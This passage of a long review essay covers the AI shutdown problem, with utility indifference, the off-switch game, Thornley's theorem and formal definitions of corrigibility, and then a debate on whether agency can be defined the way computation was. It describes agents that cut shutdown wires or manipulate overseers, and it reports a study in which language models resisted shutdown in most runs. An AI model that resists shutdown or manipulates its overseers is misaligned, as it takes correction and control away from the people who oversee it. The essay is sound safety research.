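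Both motives disappear if shutdown is worth exactly 10. The agent then expects 10 if it leaves the button alone and 9 if it pays to interfere. But a fixed payment stops working when the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery and now expects 50 from its task, it again has a reason to avoid shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore adjust the payment to the agent's situation, using a variation on Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference. Let U_N be the agent's ordinary utility and U_S a utility function that rewards a proper shutdown. If someone presses the button after the agent has taken action a, the agent receives U_S + f(a), where

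f(a) = E(U_N | no press, a) − E(U_S | press, a)

After a press, the agent can no longer change f(a), so it maximizes U_S by shutting down. Before a press, its expected utility is E(U_N | no press, a) whether or not anyone presses the button, so it will not give up any expected utility to make a press more or less likely.

The agent also won't give up any value to keep the button working. Suppose it could use the button's wire in its task, which would raise the task's value from 10 to 10.1, and that U_S gives −1,000 if the agent fails to shut down after a press. If it cuts the wire, f(a) rises to 1,010.1, so the agent expects 10.1 even if someone presses the button. It therefore cuts the wire for a gain of 0.1. For the same reason, an agent that writes the control software for construction machines would not spend a minute making them stop when someone presses the button. Arbital's *Utility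 indifference* lists making the agent want to preserve the switch as one of the technique's aims, but this formula does not achieve that. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure, but agents that use it still act as if they had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

The formula that Soares and colleagues used also rewards the agent for having the button pressed when a gamble goes badly. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E(U_N | no press) is 10, and the agent builds the arm. Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals might solve this problem, which they compare to the "managing the news"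 that critics say evidential decision theory recommends.

Jessica Taylor's causal indifference, from 2016, uses counterfactuals in this way. As Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe it, the agent maximises

E(U_N | do(no press)) + E(U_S | do(press))

Pearl's do-operator sets the button from outside, so the agent ignores its own influence on whether anyone presses it. The arm no longer helps, because the coin is still fair when we set the button to "no press". Cutting the wire adds 0.1 to the first term and subtracts 1,000 from the second, so the agent leaves the wire alone. But the agent still has no reason to tell people what they need to know to decide whether to press the button.

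### Deferring to a human's judgement

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a human's press of the off switch as information about what the human wants. The robot's objective is to maximise the human's utility, but it is uncertain what the human wants. It can take an action worth U to the human, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

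Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once has an expected value of 8 − 4 = 4. If the robot waits, a rational human allows the action when it is good and switches the robot off when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the human is rational, waiting is never worse than the other options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, unlike an agent that receives too much compensation for shutdown.

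The result depends on several conditions:

- The human must choose well enough. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, so the robot should ignore the human if e is above one third. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch.
- The robot must be uncertain. If it is sure that the action is worth 10, waiting gains nothing, and it loses something if the human might make a mistake.
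- The human must be the robot's only source of information. Otherwise the robot might disable the switch, find out what the human wants in some other way, and then decide for itself.
- The robot must be uncertain about the right things. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that maximises people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what produces it. It would want to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

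*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers every possible combination of beliefs and human errors, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Designers cannot simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would no longer know which actions to propose. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems in practice usually have settled goals, which would remove the robot's reason to wait. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, an AI system learns from rewards when to ask for oversight, so its deference depends on how well the designers chose those rewards.

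### Thornley's theorem and its escape routes

In 2024 Elliott Thornley defined the shutdown problem as the problem of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, do not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) sets out one of Thornley's theorems about such agents. The theorem has six assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive and do not depend on which other options are available. The agent prefers a higher chance of something better, and does not mind exchanging one prospect for another that it likes equally. It plans by reasoning backwards from the end, and it does not care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what happens afterwards.

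By the theorem, such an agent will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects without a press to what it expects after one. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause a press. An agent with complete preferences will do neither only if it is exactly indifferent between the two, and even a small improvement to the task then gives it a reason to interfere.

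Thornley proposes to drop completeness. The agent would have preferences only between histories of the same length, and a preferential gap between any two of different lengths. Slightly improving one of the two would not make the agent prefer it. If the agent also compares its options separately for each length, it has no reason to pay to prevent a shutdown. Suppose that doing so costs one coin. Whatever length results, the agent ends up with one coin fewer than it could have had at that length.

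Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in 2026. The agents move through a grid, collect coins, and can step on a button that delays their shutdown. The training rewards them for collecting as many coins as possible in the time they have and for making every available run length equally likely. They learned to do both almost perfectly, so when two run lengths are available, they still delay their shutdown about half of the time.

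Thorstad objects that the agents also give up a great deal of performance. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin before the shutdown, or 100 coins if it delays the shutdown. An agent that delays half of the time collects 50.5 coins on average, and the loss grows with the number of coins available later. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not count this loss, because it compares the agent only with others that run equally long. Whether the loss matters depends on who should decide how long the agent runs. If the operators should, an agent that gives up coins rather than delay the shutdown is doing what they want.

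Thorstad's other objection concerns the assumption about tampering. A dog may want to eat something it has found in the street and still drop it when told to. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep running if nobody objects and to shut down if someone asks. If it cares about people's wishes, it is not indifferent between granting a request and evading it. The request is also evidence that continuing would be dangerous, as in the off-switch game. Thornley argues that an aversion to tampering would be hard to train, but Thorstad replies that it needs separate training only if the agent would otherwise ignore people's wishes. But corrigibility is supposed to help when designers have got an agent's goals wrong, and those mistakes may include its concern for people's wishes.

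The experimental evidence is limited. Thorstad describes a 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When told to allow it, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted in 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained that complying meant asking for the next problem. The results therefore partly measure how models interpret conflicting instructions. *ShutdownMod* (2026) allows broader tests by inserting shutdown requests at different points in recordings of AI systems at work.

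### Definitions by results and by priorities

Carey and Everitt define a property of behaviour, which one can test without knowing an agent's motives. An agent is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: P(shutdown | do(request)) = 1. If the human asks for a shutdown, the agent and everything it has built shut down.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human asks for a shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, continuing would be worse than shutting down.
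- Caution: E(U | do(shutdown)) ≥ 0, where U is the human's utility and 0 is a neutral level. This prevents the agent from making itself indispensable, so that nobody dares to switch it off.

Such an agent never leaves the human below the neutral level on average. If continuing would be worse than a shutdown, the human asks for a shutdown and the agent complies. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as a shutdown, and the caution condition ensures that a shutdown is at least neutral.

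An agent could also shut down at the right times without obeying the human. Carey and Everitt imagine a chatbot that manipulates its users into asking for the opposite of what they want and does the opposite of what they ask. It stops exactly when it should, but it would fail users who simply wanted it to obey. Carey and Everitt proved that obedience and vigilance are together equivalent to a form of human control in which the human does at least as well as with a shutdown, even after any change in the human's wishes and behaviour that leaves the human vigilant.

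But vigilance and caution are defined in terms of what is actually good for the human. If designers could write that down, they could build an agent that maximises it and would have little need for instructions. The definition also permits some manipulation. As Carey and Everitt point out, an agent could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant human would still let it continue.

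*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the agent several utility functions in strict order of priority. Obeying commands comes first, then preserving access to the off switch and being truthful, and finally the ordinary task. The agent considers the task only when choosing between policies that do equally well on everything above it. Such a strict ranking violates the continuity axiom of expected utility.

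The paper's main theorem covers a single round of an off-switch game in which the players may have different information. Under the theorem, the best policy waits for the human and preserves the switch, even when an agent that only maximised expected reward would not. The policy then performs the task as well as these priorities allow. The theorem assumes that each utility function measures what its name suggests. If the one for truthfulness checked only whether each statement was true, for example, the agent could still persuade its overseer not to press the button by leaving out the most important facts. Nayebi (2026) restates the conditions of Soares and colleagues as a definition, in which a corrigible agent "willingly" shuts down. That word brings back the question of motives, which Carey and Everitt avoided.

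### Four notions under one word

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair expects that there is a natural concept of corrigible agents. But researchers use "corrigible" for at least four properties: permitting shutdown, preserving the means of correction, not manipulating the overseer, and helping the overseer correct mistakes. An agent can have some of these without the others.

| Agent | Permits shutdown | Preserves the means | Does not manipulate | Helps correct |
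|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops when asked, but builds machines that don't | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Wants only to be shut down | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Notices a fault in itself and keeps quiet | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reports its faults, but disables its switch | No | No | Yes | Yes |

An agent that follows the formula of Soares and colleagues can behave like the one in the first row, and an agent with causal indifference like the one in the third. The robot in the off-switch game might behave like the one in the last if it thinks the human makes too many mistakes. *Shutdown seeking AI* (Goldstein, 2024) recommends building agents whose goal is to be shut down. An agent with access to its own off button would press it, so if it escaped human control it would shut down instead of doing harm. Without access, it would have a reason to manipulate people into pressing the button, though Goldstein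 considers this problem less serious than Soares and colleagues do.

An empty Python terminal is a useful test case for the definitions. A commenter on Altair's post suggests that it is in a sense already a corrigible AI, because it does whatever one tells it to do in Python, but that something seems to be missing, which the commenter finds hard to identify. The terminal satisfies MIRI's definition because it has no incentive to resist or deceive anyone. It is also shutdown instructable, since it closes on command and does no harm while idle. Thornley's conditions exclude it, but only because it doesn't pursue any goals competently, which is unrelated to accepting correction.

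The list from Soares and colleagues gives a better reason to exclude the command prompt. The prompt will not report a broken safety measure, and on command it will start a program that nobody can stop. If someone mistypes a delete command, it deletes the wrong files without a warning. It cannot help its user notice and correct mistakes, and none of these formal definitions directly requires that ability. Such help would also require some idea of what the user would consider a mistake, and people's behaviour alone does not reveal their goals.

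### The concept or the utility function

*Absolutist AI* (2023) says corrigibility research has reached something of an impasse, and links this to the belief that advanced agents will maximise expected value. Soares and colleagues also thought a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation. But expected utility alone does not rule out an obedient agent. If outcomes are whole histories, every policy maximises some utility function, including a policy of always shutting down on request, never tampering with the button and building only machines that obey it. The conflict arises when the agent's utility depends only on the results of its task. *"Intelligent" (Usually) Implies "Incorrigible"*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, goes further and claims that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will probably ruin at least one of the two properties. The theorems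 do not establish this without further assumptions about what capable systems will want.

A utility function over histories still has to specify which histories count as obedient. This is easy in a model with one button, but harder for an agent halfway through constructing a building. Soares and colleagues ask whether it should stop all its machines at once, which might endanger people nearby, or first take down what it has built, which might mean running for several more days. It is also unclear how much effort the agent should spend on remaining easy to shut down. If this took priority over everything else, the agent might use up its resources checking the button again and again.

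Manipulation is the hardest part to define. Soares and colleagues consider actions by which an agent gives up some utility to make its programmers less likely to press the shutdown button, and note that not all of these are manipulative. For example, an agent may take extra care that the machines it builds obey the button, and its programmers may then see less reason to press it. Forbidding all influence on the overseer would also rule out honest warnings that help the overseer find mistakes. A penalty for manipulation requires a definition, and the agent would then have a reason to look for ways to change people's beliefs without meeting that definition. According to *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), a system that lets people amend its goals similarly has an incentive to manipulate people into removing whatever prevents it from getting a higher score.

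## Whether agency can be defined as computation was

Altair expects agency and corrigibility to have exact definitions because computation turned out to have one. In *Agent foundations*, which he posted in August 2025, he compares his work with the early theory of computation, though he does not lay out a formal argument. We can reconstruct one as follows:

1. Agency, like computation, does not depend on what a system is made of.
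2. People already have enough experience of agents to work out what agency is.
3. Under similar conditions, people found the definition of computation by thinking, without experiments.
4. So people can find a definition of agency in the same way.

Altair places this kind of research somewhere between mathematics and science, because it studies something in the real world by proving theorems. He admits that researchers are still working out which mathematical objects to study.

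### Material and experience

The first premise explains why thinking might be enough. A chess program makes the same moves on a laptop as on a supercomputer if both have time to finish, so we can study it without knowing which machine it runs on. Most definitions of agency likewise mention policies, observations and goals, but not neurons or silicon.

The premise is weaker for agents with limited computation. In Russell and Subramanian's example of an agent with an unknown deadline, doubling the machine's speed changed which procedure was best. Demski has pointed out that any theory of bounded rationality must depend on the hardware if it distinguishes, for example, a method that takes n² steps from one that takes n³. Independence from material doesn't guarantee a single definition either. Money can be metal, paper or database entries, yet economists measure the money supply in several ways.

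Altair supports the second premise by contrasting agents with matter. Everyday observations of matter fit many different theories, so chemists needed a lot of experimental data. He thinks that decades of ordinary life and long discussions with other researchers have given him all the data about agents that he needs. He does not yet understand these data, much as a mathematician may have all the axioms and still not know whether a conjecture is true.

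But Altair also says that some experience is necessary. He doubts that Archimedes could have discovered the theory of computation, because although people who calculated lived all around him, nothing in his life suggested the idea of a computing machine. Altair thinks people in the time of Charles Babbage, who designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century, could have discovered it. Archimedes would not have known what he was missing, so it is hard for us to tell whether our position with respect to agency is like his or like Babbage's.

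In 1936 people largely agreed about which procedures were calculations and whether somebody had carried one out correctly, but people today agree less about whether a thermostat or a company is an agent.

An anonymous critic who commented on *Agent foundations* thinks that Altair does lack data. People behave like agents in some respects and not in others, and the critic wants a theory of agency to explain which. That seems to require observing people, or the AI models that anyone can now test. Altair wrote in 2025 that experiments on existing models would not help him, because those models did not display the phenomenon he was trying to understand. The critic replied that a theory that explains nothing about people or current AI systems may explain nothing about future AI systems either.

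### What Turing was trying to do

Altair wrote that Turing studied computation so that people could build better computers. Two readers of *Agent foundations* questioned this. One, gjm, thought that Turing's practical work on computers came from his theory. The other, dsj, recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing developed the theory to solve Hilbert's decision problem, a problem in pure mathematics. Altair answered that he was not very confident of his account.

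The correction helps his argument by showing that a theory can become useful to engineers even if nobody designed it for them. But it also removes a similarity between the two cases. Turing had a precise question, and he could tell that his definition was good enough because it answered that question. Agent foundations has no single problem of this kind. The shutdown problem perhaps comes closest, but researchers disagree about what would count as solving it.

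Altair also mentions that people invented programming languages that could express any computation before building computers to run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before building quantum computers. However, the theory of quantum computing started from a definition of computation and a physical theory that experiments had already confirmed, so it is a better example of what researchers can do with the right concepts than of how they find them.

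### Computation as a rare success

Even if all three premises are true, they concern only one successful definition, that of computation. The critic argues that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition. Comparing agency with computation would then assume what Altair needs to show, that agency can be defined neatly too.

The critic supports this by quoting from a 2023 comment by the AI researcher Connor Leahy on Wei Dai's *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, but the passage isn't about agency. Wei Dai had asked why so few people work on metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how to do it well. Leahy replied that the word might not refer to anything coherent, and that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there are no correct preferences. He mentioned computation as a case where people did find a deep equivalence between different approaches.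 Another reader of the post thought a theory of agents was a better starting point than metaphilosophy, because one could use it to model agents that think about philosophical questions. Leahy's comment therefore gives one example of success and some of possible failure, but doesn't show which of these agency resembles.

A commenter called aysja answered the critic by listing other concepts that came from philosophical or mathematical thinking. The list includes Galileo's concept of instantaneous velocity, Einstein's thought experiments about simultaneity, formal logic, information theory and Erwin Schrödinger's prediction that genetic material would be an "aperiodic crystal", a molecule with an orderly but non-repeating structure. The critic had said that we hear only about the mathematics that later proved useful. Aysja replied that most experiments also lead nowhere, and that the success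 rate matters less if the few successes are very valuable.

The critic responded that the theories on this list survived because scientists later tested them and discarded their rivals. This is true of relativity and Schrödinger's prediction, but less clearly of formal logic, which people judge mainly by whether it captures good reasoning. The list shows that people have made notions other than computation exact by thinking, but it can't show how often such attempts succeed, because it contains only successes. The closest comparisons are perhaps with Gödel's attempt to find an absolute definition of definability, which led to two definitions, and with the definition of feasible computation, which doesn't fit all the clear cases. In both cases, researchers already had Turing's example to follow but were less successful than he was.

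### Mathematics without experiments

The critic's other main objection is that without experiments, nothing shows that the mathematics describes real agents. For every simplified model that predicts a complicated system well, there are many similar-looking models that leave out something essential. All of them may have elegant theorems, so we cannot choose a model by its elegance.

Altair replied that he had used "experiments" to mean only some kinds of contact with reality. He said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions were realistic when he formulated a conjecture. He intended to apply his theory once it made strong claims, but after more than three years it did not yet do so, and he would not be surprised if that took a few more years.

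Nate Showell, another commenter, compared agent foundations with string theory, which physicists can hardly test because its distinctive effects occur at energies far beyond any experiment. He argued that agent foundations researchers similarly avoid tests by studying idealised superintelligent systems. Altair said this misunderstands the field, and that he wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This seems hard to reconcile with his claim that existing models do not display the phenomenon. If a finished theory would make predictions about current systems, experiments on those systems could already help researchers choose between unfinished theories. Wyeth's prediction that language models would do reasonably well on the output of random programs offers a small test of this kind.

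In *Agent foundations*, Altair mentions two sciences that got far without the usual experiments. Cosmologists developed a precise theory of the early universe although they could not intervene in it, and nuclear physicists got their first reactors and bombs mostly right. But cosmologists had telescopes, and nuclear physicists had measured how neutrons behave in uranium before they built a reactor. Both sciences relied on new observations, so these examples show only that a science can do without one decisive experiment.

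The comparison with computation led Mateusz Bagiński to take seriously the idea that researchers might be able to define agency with only whiteboards, paper and proof-checking software. But he thinks agents may be more like complex systems such as ecosystems and economies. Researchers can prove some theorems about these systems, but they often have to observe or simulate one to find out what it will do.

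Bagiński's example is Kleiber's law, which says that an animal's energy use grows roughly as the 3/4 power of its mass. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. The physicist Geoffrey West and colleagues explained the law by analysing the branching networks that distribute resources through the body. This is the kind of mathematical explanation that Altair hopes for, but biologists had to measure many animals before anyone knew there was a law to explain. The theory of agents might depend on similarly surprising observations.

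In a dialogue about how scientific paradigms form, Altair and Elizabeth discuss chaos theory, which Altair considers similar to agent foundations because both are closer to mathematics than to ordinary science. The mathematics of chaos is exact, but the meteorologist Edward Lorenz came across the phenomenon in 1961 while running a computer simulation of the weather.

Kaarel, another commenter on *Agent foundations*, doubts that we should expect a single theory of agents. He thinks people have studied thinking for centuries, in work that includes Pascal's on probability, Darwin's on evolution, Turing's on computation and Noam Chomsky's on syntax. He expects this study to keep branching and to resolve particular questions without ever arriving at a final theory. On this view, the definition of computation is one result in that study, and we have no particular reason to expect another result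 to settle the rest.

### Momentum or fitness

The disagreement about agency is older than Altair's post. In *Realism about rationality*, Ngo (2018) asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation, mass times velocity, and prove theorems about it. Biologists need the concept of fitness, but they can't write a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of its basic traits, because fitness depends on all its genes, its whole body and its environment.

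Ngo called the first view "realism about rationality". Someone who holds it will find it natural to think that there is a simple and powerful theory of intelligence and an ideal decision theory, and that contradictory preferences are a serious flaw even when they do no obvious harm. Ngo was sceptical, mainly because human brains and neural networks are both very messy. He did not count AIXI as a simple theory of intelligence, just as he would not count physics as a simple theory of biology, because each may in principle imply the behaviour we want to understand without explaining it in useful terms.

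In the discussion, a reader called Villiam defended the search for simple theories with a story about two groups of early astronomers. One believes that planets move in circles, and the other believes that nature is too complicated for any exact rule. The first group is wrong about circles, but its successors discover the true orbits, while the second group has no reason to look for them. Ngo answered that planets are an unusually favourable case. If the groups were studying what makes people happy or companies succeed, the second could make progress through trial and error, while the first might spend a long time on elegant equations with unrealistic assumptions.

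Vanessa Kosoy objected to the example of fitness. Biologists do use mathematical models of evolution, in which fitness is roughly the expected number of an organism's descendants. If carriers of a gene leave 1% more descendants than non-carriers, then in a simple model the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 1% per generation. A gene that starts in one individual in 1,000 therefore reaches half the population after about 700 generations. The model takes the 1% advantage as given and doesn't explain it. Expected utility theory likewise takes a utility function as given and determines which choices follow from it.

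Kosoy also argued for distinguishing a theory of intelligence from a description of one intelligent system. The coastline of Africa has no simple equation, because Africa is just one of countless possible continents, but there can be a fairly simple theory of how planets form continents and which shapes are likely. Similarly, a human brain may be full of accidents of evolution, while the general theory of what minds can do is simple. Kosoy expects such a theory to exist because rationality is in a sense more fundamental than physics, since we use it to find the correct physical theory.

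One reader replied that algorithms do not get simpler as they get better. The ordinary way of multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps. Another method divides each matrix into four blocks and uses seven block multiplications instead of eight, but more additions. Repeating this within the blocks takes about n^2.8 steps. Methods that take about n^2.4 steps are far more complicated. If intelligence is similar, the best algorithms for it may be too complicated for anyone to understand.

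Kosoy thought that a theory could deal with this too. Perhaps matrix multiplication has a best possible exponent, and people can understand both an algorithm that gets close to it and a proof that no algorithm does better. Or perhaps better algorithms keep getting more complicated without limit, and people can prove that. In either case, we would understand the problem, even if we did not understand every algorithm. Legg's theorem that powerful predictors must be complex is a result of the second kind. But it also shows the limits of Kosoy's reply, because someone who has to decide whether a particular AI system is safe needs to know about that system, and a proof that all good systems are complicated would offer little help.

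Demski accepted the comparison with fitness but denied that it counted against his research. Evolutionary biologists consider fitness important even though their models assume, for example, that generations never overlap and that individuals mate at random. He expects theories of agency to be about as realistic as these models. He suggested that physics and social psychology would make a clearer contrast. He thinks critics of agent foundations resemble people who tell biologists that they don't need a theory of evolution, even though the many similarities between animals need explaining.

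Another participant answered that biologists who want to know how antidepressants work learn more by studying what happens when an animal takes one than by studying what makes animals fit. More generally, the participant argued that people can build complicated things only from concepts that almost never fail. For example, a programmer who adds two numbers in Python does not have to think about the circuits underneath. If the theory of agency only ever makes rough predictions, engineers will not be able to rely on it in this way.

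Demski replied that biologists have built on the concept of fitness, for example in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help relatives that share their genes. Demski also argued that people who design secure computer systems do not need an exact model of every attacker, only an argument that rests on a few assumptions, each very likely to be true. An approximate theory of agency could be useful if it provided such arguments. This seems right, but several results in the field depend on assumptions that are not very likely to hold exactly, such as the assumption in the off-switch game that the human is perfectly rational.

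In 2020 Ngo restated the disagreement as one about how much we can learn about the AI systems people worry about from the limiting case of unlimited intelligence. But in a 2025 comment on *Agent foundations*, he wrote that he now basically endorses something very close to realism about rationality, and that we should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. He had earlier given sociology as an example of a field where elegant equations might mislead. He did not explain there why he changed his mind, so the comment gives us little reason to agree with him. He endorsed Kaarel's description of a broad study of thinking, to which he would add game theory, rather than simply adopting Altair's position. He has also written elsewhere that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on AI because the principles of agency are the same at every scale.

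### Agency and life

Wyeth, who works in agent foundations, proposes a different comparison in *We are confused about agency*. Researchers in the field often use the title phrase when they argue that AI development should be delayed until mathematicians have made more progress. Wyeth finds the phrase misleading because statistics, economics, game theory and several other fields already study agency and share powerful concepts such as probability. He is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong word for our state of knowledge.

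Wyeth thinks agency resembles biological life. All living things are subject to natural selection and the laws of thermodynamics, and most or all carry genetic information in DNA. But they use an enormous variety of mechanisms that we could not derive from any short definition of life. Agents likewise face common problems, often solve them in similar ways, and cannot exceed certain limits, but the details vary between kinds of agent. If this is right, researchers should expect to find many useful theorems but no single definition that implies them all.

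One reader responded that the phrase has a more specific meaning. Researchers have a theory of agency, expected utility theory, but its anomalies suggest that a much better theory remains to be found. The reader compared this to physics before Einstein, when physicists successfully used the concepts of space and time in many equations but would have been wrong to conclude from this that they understood space and time.

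Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but he does not expect a very clean theory of agents with limited computation. He sees no general reason to expect simple laws for such agents, though there may be one in physics. He noted that Einstein started from a definite problem, which was that the speed of light is the same for all observers in uniform motion. He thinks making AI safe is more like landing on the moon than discovering relativity, because engineers have a specific goal and can work directly on the obstacles.

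Another reader argued that a better theory should contain the old one as a special case, as relativity contains Newton's laws for slow-moving objects. By this argument, a theory of agents with a limit b on their computation should turn into the theory of ideal agents as b grows. Wyeth agreed that a clean theory of limited agents would have this property, but replied that this does not show that such a theory exists. The same reader compared AI safety research today with rocketry when engineers had little more than the basic equation relating a rocket's speed to its fuel.

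Expected utility has anomalies. Agents can avoid losses without complete preferences, infra-Bayesian agents have reasons to violate the independence axiom, and nobody has defined the counterfactuals that an agent needs when it knows its own source code. If these were all signs of one better theory, we might expect the attempted repairs to be similar. So far they are not. One drops an axiom about preferences, another changes how agents handle uncertainty, and a third has agents choose a policy instead of an action. This supports Wyeth, but only weakly, because physicists before Einstein also had several unconnected repairs that one theory later replaced.

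The history of biology makes the comparison with life less reassuring. A third reader pointed out that biologists could have made Wyeth's argument before Darwin, or before they knew how genes regulate one another. After Carl Linnaeus classified living things in the eighteenth century, a biologist might have thought the basic concepts were in place, although the most important ones were still missing. Wyeth accepted this as a fair test. He suspects that today's understanding of agency is more formal, complete and unified than biology was in 1800, but says he does not know the history well enough to be sure.

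Wyeth gives a further reason to doubt that a theory of agency could ever be complete. Agents invent theories and then use them, so a theory of agency keeps expanding to include other subjects. If it includes the rule for updating probabilities, it is unclear why it should exclude the rest of statistics. Turing's analysis avoids this problem because it describes a person calculating by rote, who never improves the method. Wyeth does think that researchers lack important concepts for some narrower questions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He considers it more useful to say that we are confused about these questions than about agency.

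### What a refutation would have to show

Critics of agent foundations usually argue that success is unlikely. One writer on the forum LessWrong has proposed looking instead for a principled argument that the field's central aim is impossible. People who lose faith in the aim now stop working on it, and nobody learns whether they were right. Even a failed refutation would be useful, because the gap in it might point to an untried approach.

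The proposal is modeled on Immanuel Kant's criticism of the proofs of God's existence. According to the proposal, Kant distinguished three concepts of God: one that does not refer to any universe, one that assumes only that a universe exists, and one that also uses the order we find in it. He argued that none of the three has enough content for a proof. The proposal uses only the structure of this argument. One would list the levels of abstraction at which agency could be defined, list the possible definitions at each level, and show that none has enough content for the theorems that researchers want.

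Computation illustrates what the levels might be. The most abstract level concerns what a Turing machine can compute at all. Below it, in order, are how many steps a computation takes, what is feasible in a universe like ours, and what a particular chip or brain does. Even at the most abstract level, one can prove that Turing machines and the lambda calculus compute the same functions. One can find the level of a definition of agency by asking how different from ours a universe could be before the definition stopped working. A definition might, for example, apply in any universe with our mathematics, whatever its physical laws.

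Some results in agent foundations already look like parts of such a refutation. Every policy maximises some utility function over complete histories, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, one cannot infer a system's goal from its policy. A definition that mentions only policies and histories is therefore too weak to support a theorem that distinguishes agents from stones, or one that identifies what an agent wants.

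Refutation is harder at less abstract levels. Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes a causal graph of the environment, a known utility function and an agent that copes well with changes, and it shows that the agent's policy determines a model of its world. This is a substantial theorem about agents, so anyone attempting a refutation would have to argue that it is not one of the theorems researchers want, or that its assumptions already contain too much. Researchers would therefore first have to agree on which theorems they want. A theorem about what competent agents must know is much easier to obtain than one guaranteeing that an AI system will remain open to correction.

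A complete refutation would also have to cover definitions that nobody has thought of. Logicians faced the same difficulty with Hilbert's decision problem, and Church and Turing each overcame it by defining exactly what counts as a procedure. Nobody has yet defined as exactly what counts as a level of abstraction, or as a definition of agency at that level.

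## How the chosen comparison directs research

Researchers in agent foundations must choose problems long before anyone knows whether agency has a definition like computation's. Their choice depends largely on what they compare agency with. Those who compare it with computation as Turing defined it will look for a definition that ignores limits on time and memory. Those who have the theory of algorithms in mind will want an efficient procedure with a proven guarantee, and those who draw on physics or biology will start by studying existing agents.

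### Unlimited computation first

In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe compared the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, with Babbage's calculating machine. Gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before. But a chess position does not dictate a player's next move, let alone the opponent's reply, so Poe concluded that only a mind could play chess.

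In 1950 Claude Shannon described chess as a tree. The starting position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and each finished game is a leaf with a known result. With unlimited time, a program could play perfectly by working backwards from the leaves, giving each position the value of the best move for the player whose turn it is. But if there are about 30 legal moves at every turn, there are about 10^118 possible games of 40 moves by each player, too many for any computer to search. A practical program can search part of the tree and, at the positions where it stops, estimate the values that a full search would give.

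In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the research agenda of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares and Fallenstein (2014) wanted to do for general intelligence what Shannon had done for chess. They thought that confidence in a system requires knowing exactly what problem it should solve and why its practical methods solve it. Nobody can explain the methods before they exist, but researchers can start defining the problem at once. MIRI therefore chose problems by asking what researchers would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example with lots of computing power and very simple goals.

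One such problem is to build an agent that maximises the amount of diamond in the world. Diamond is defined exactly by its arrangement of atoms, but AIXI cannot pursue this goal because its reward depends only on what it observes, and it could do just as well by taking control of its own sensors. Even with unlimited computing power, a programmer would not know how to find the carbon atoms in an arbitrary program that models the world, especially if that program uses quantum physics instead of atoms. Soares and Fallenstein arrived at four topics from problems like this: how an agent can model a world that contains it, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and how an agent can trust a successor more intelligent than itself. They left out program verification, which they considered crucial, because many other people were already working on it.

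Engineers often build things before anyone has a theory of them, and Soares and Fallenstein feared that this would happen with AI. Causal decision theory, for example, might be good enough for building a system smarter than people even if it is wrong. They also doubted that tests could replace a theory, and cited an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The algorithm instead used tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant.

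The history of chess only partly supports the agenda. Shannon started with complete rules and an exact definition of winning, while researchers studying agency still lack an exact statement of their problem. Modern chess programs also get much of their strength from neural networks that evaluate positions, and the theory of trees doesn't explain why these networks judge so well. One critic of MIRI's approach suggested that if a problem looks impossible even with unlimited computing power, the extra power may be making it harder. The five-and-ten problem is a possible example, because the agent takes the smaller bill only if it searches long enough to find the spurious proof.

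### Efficient algorithms with guarantees

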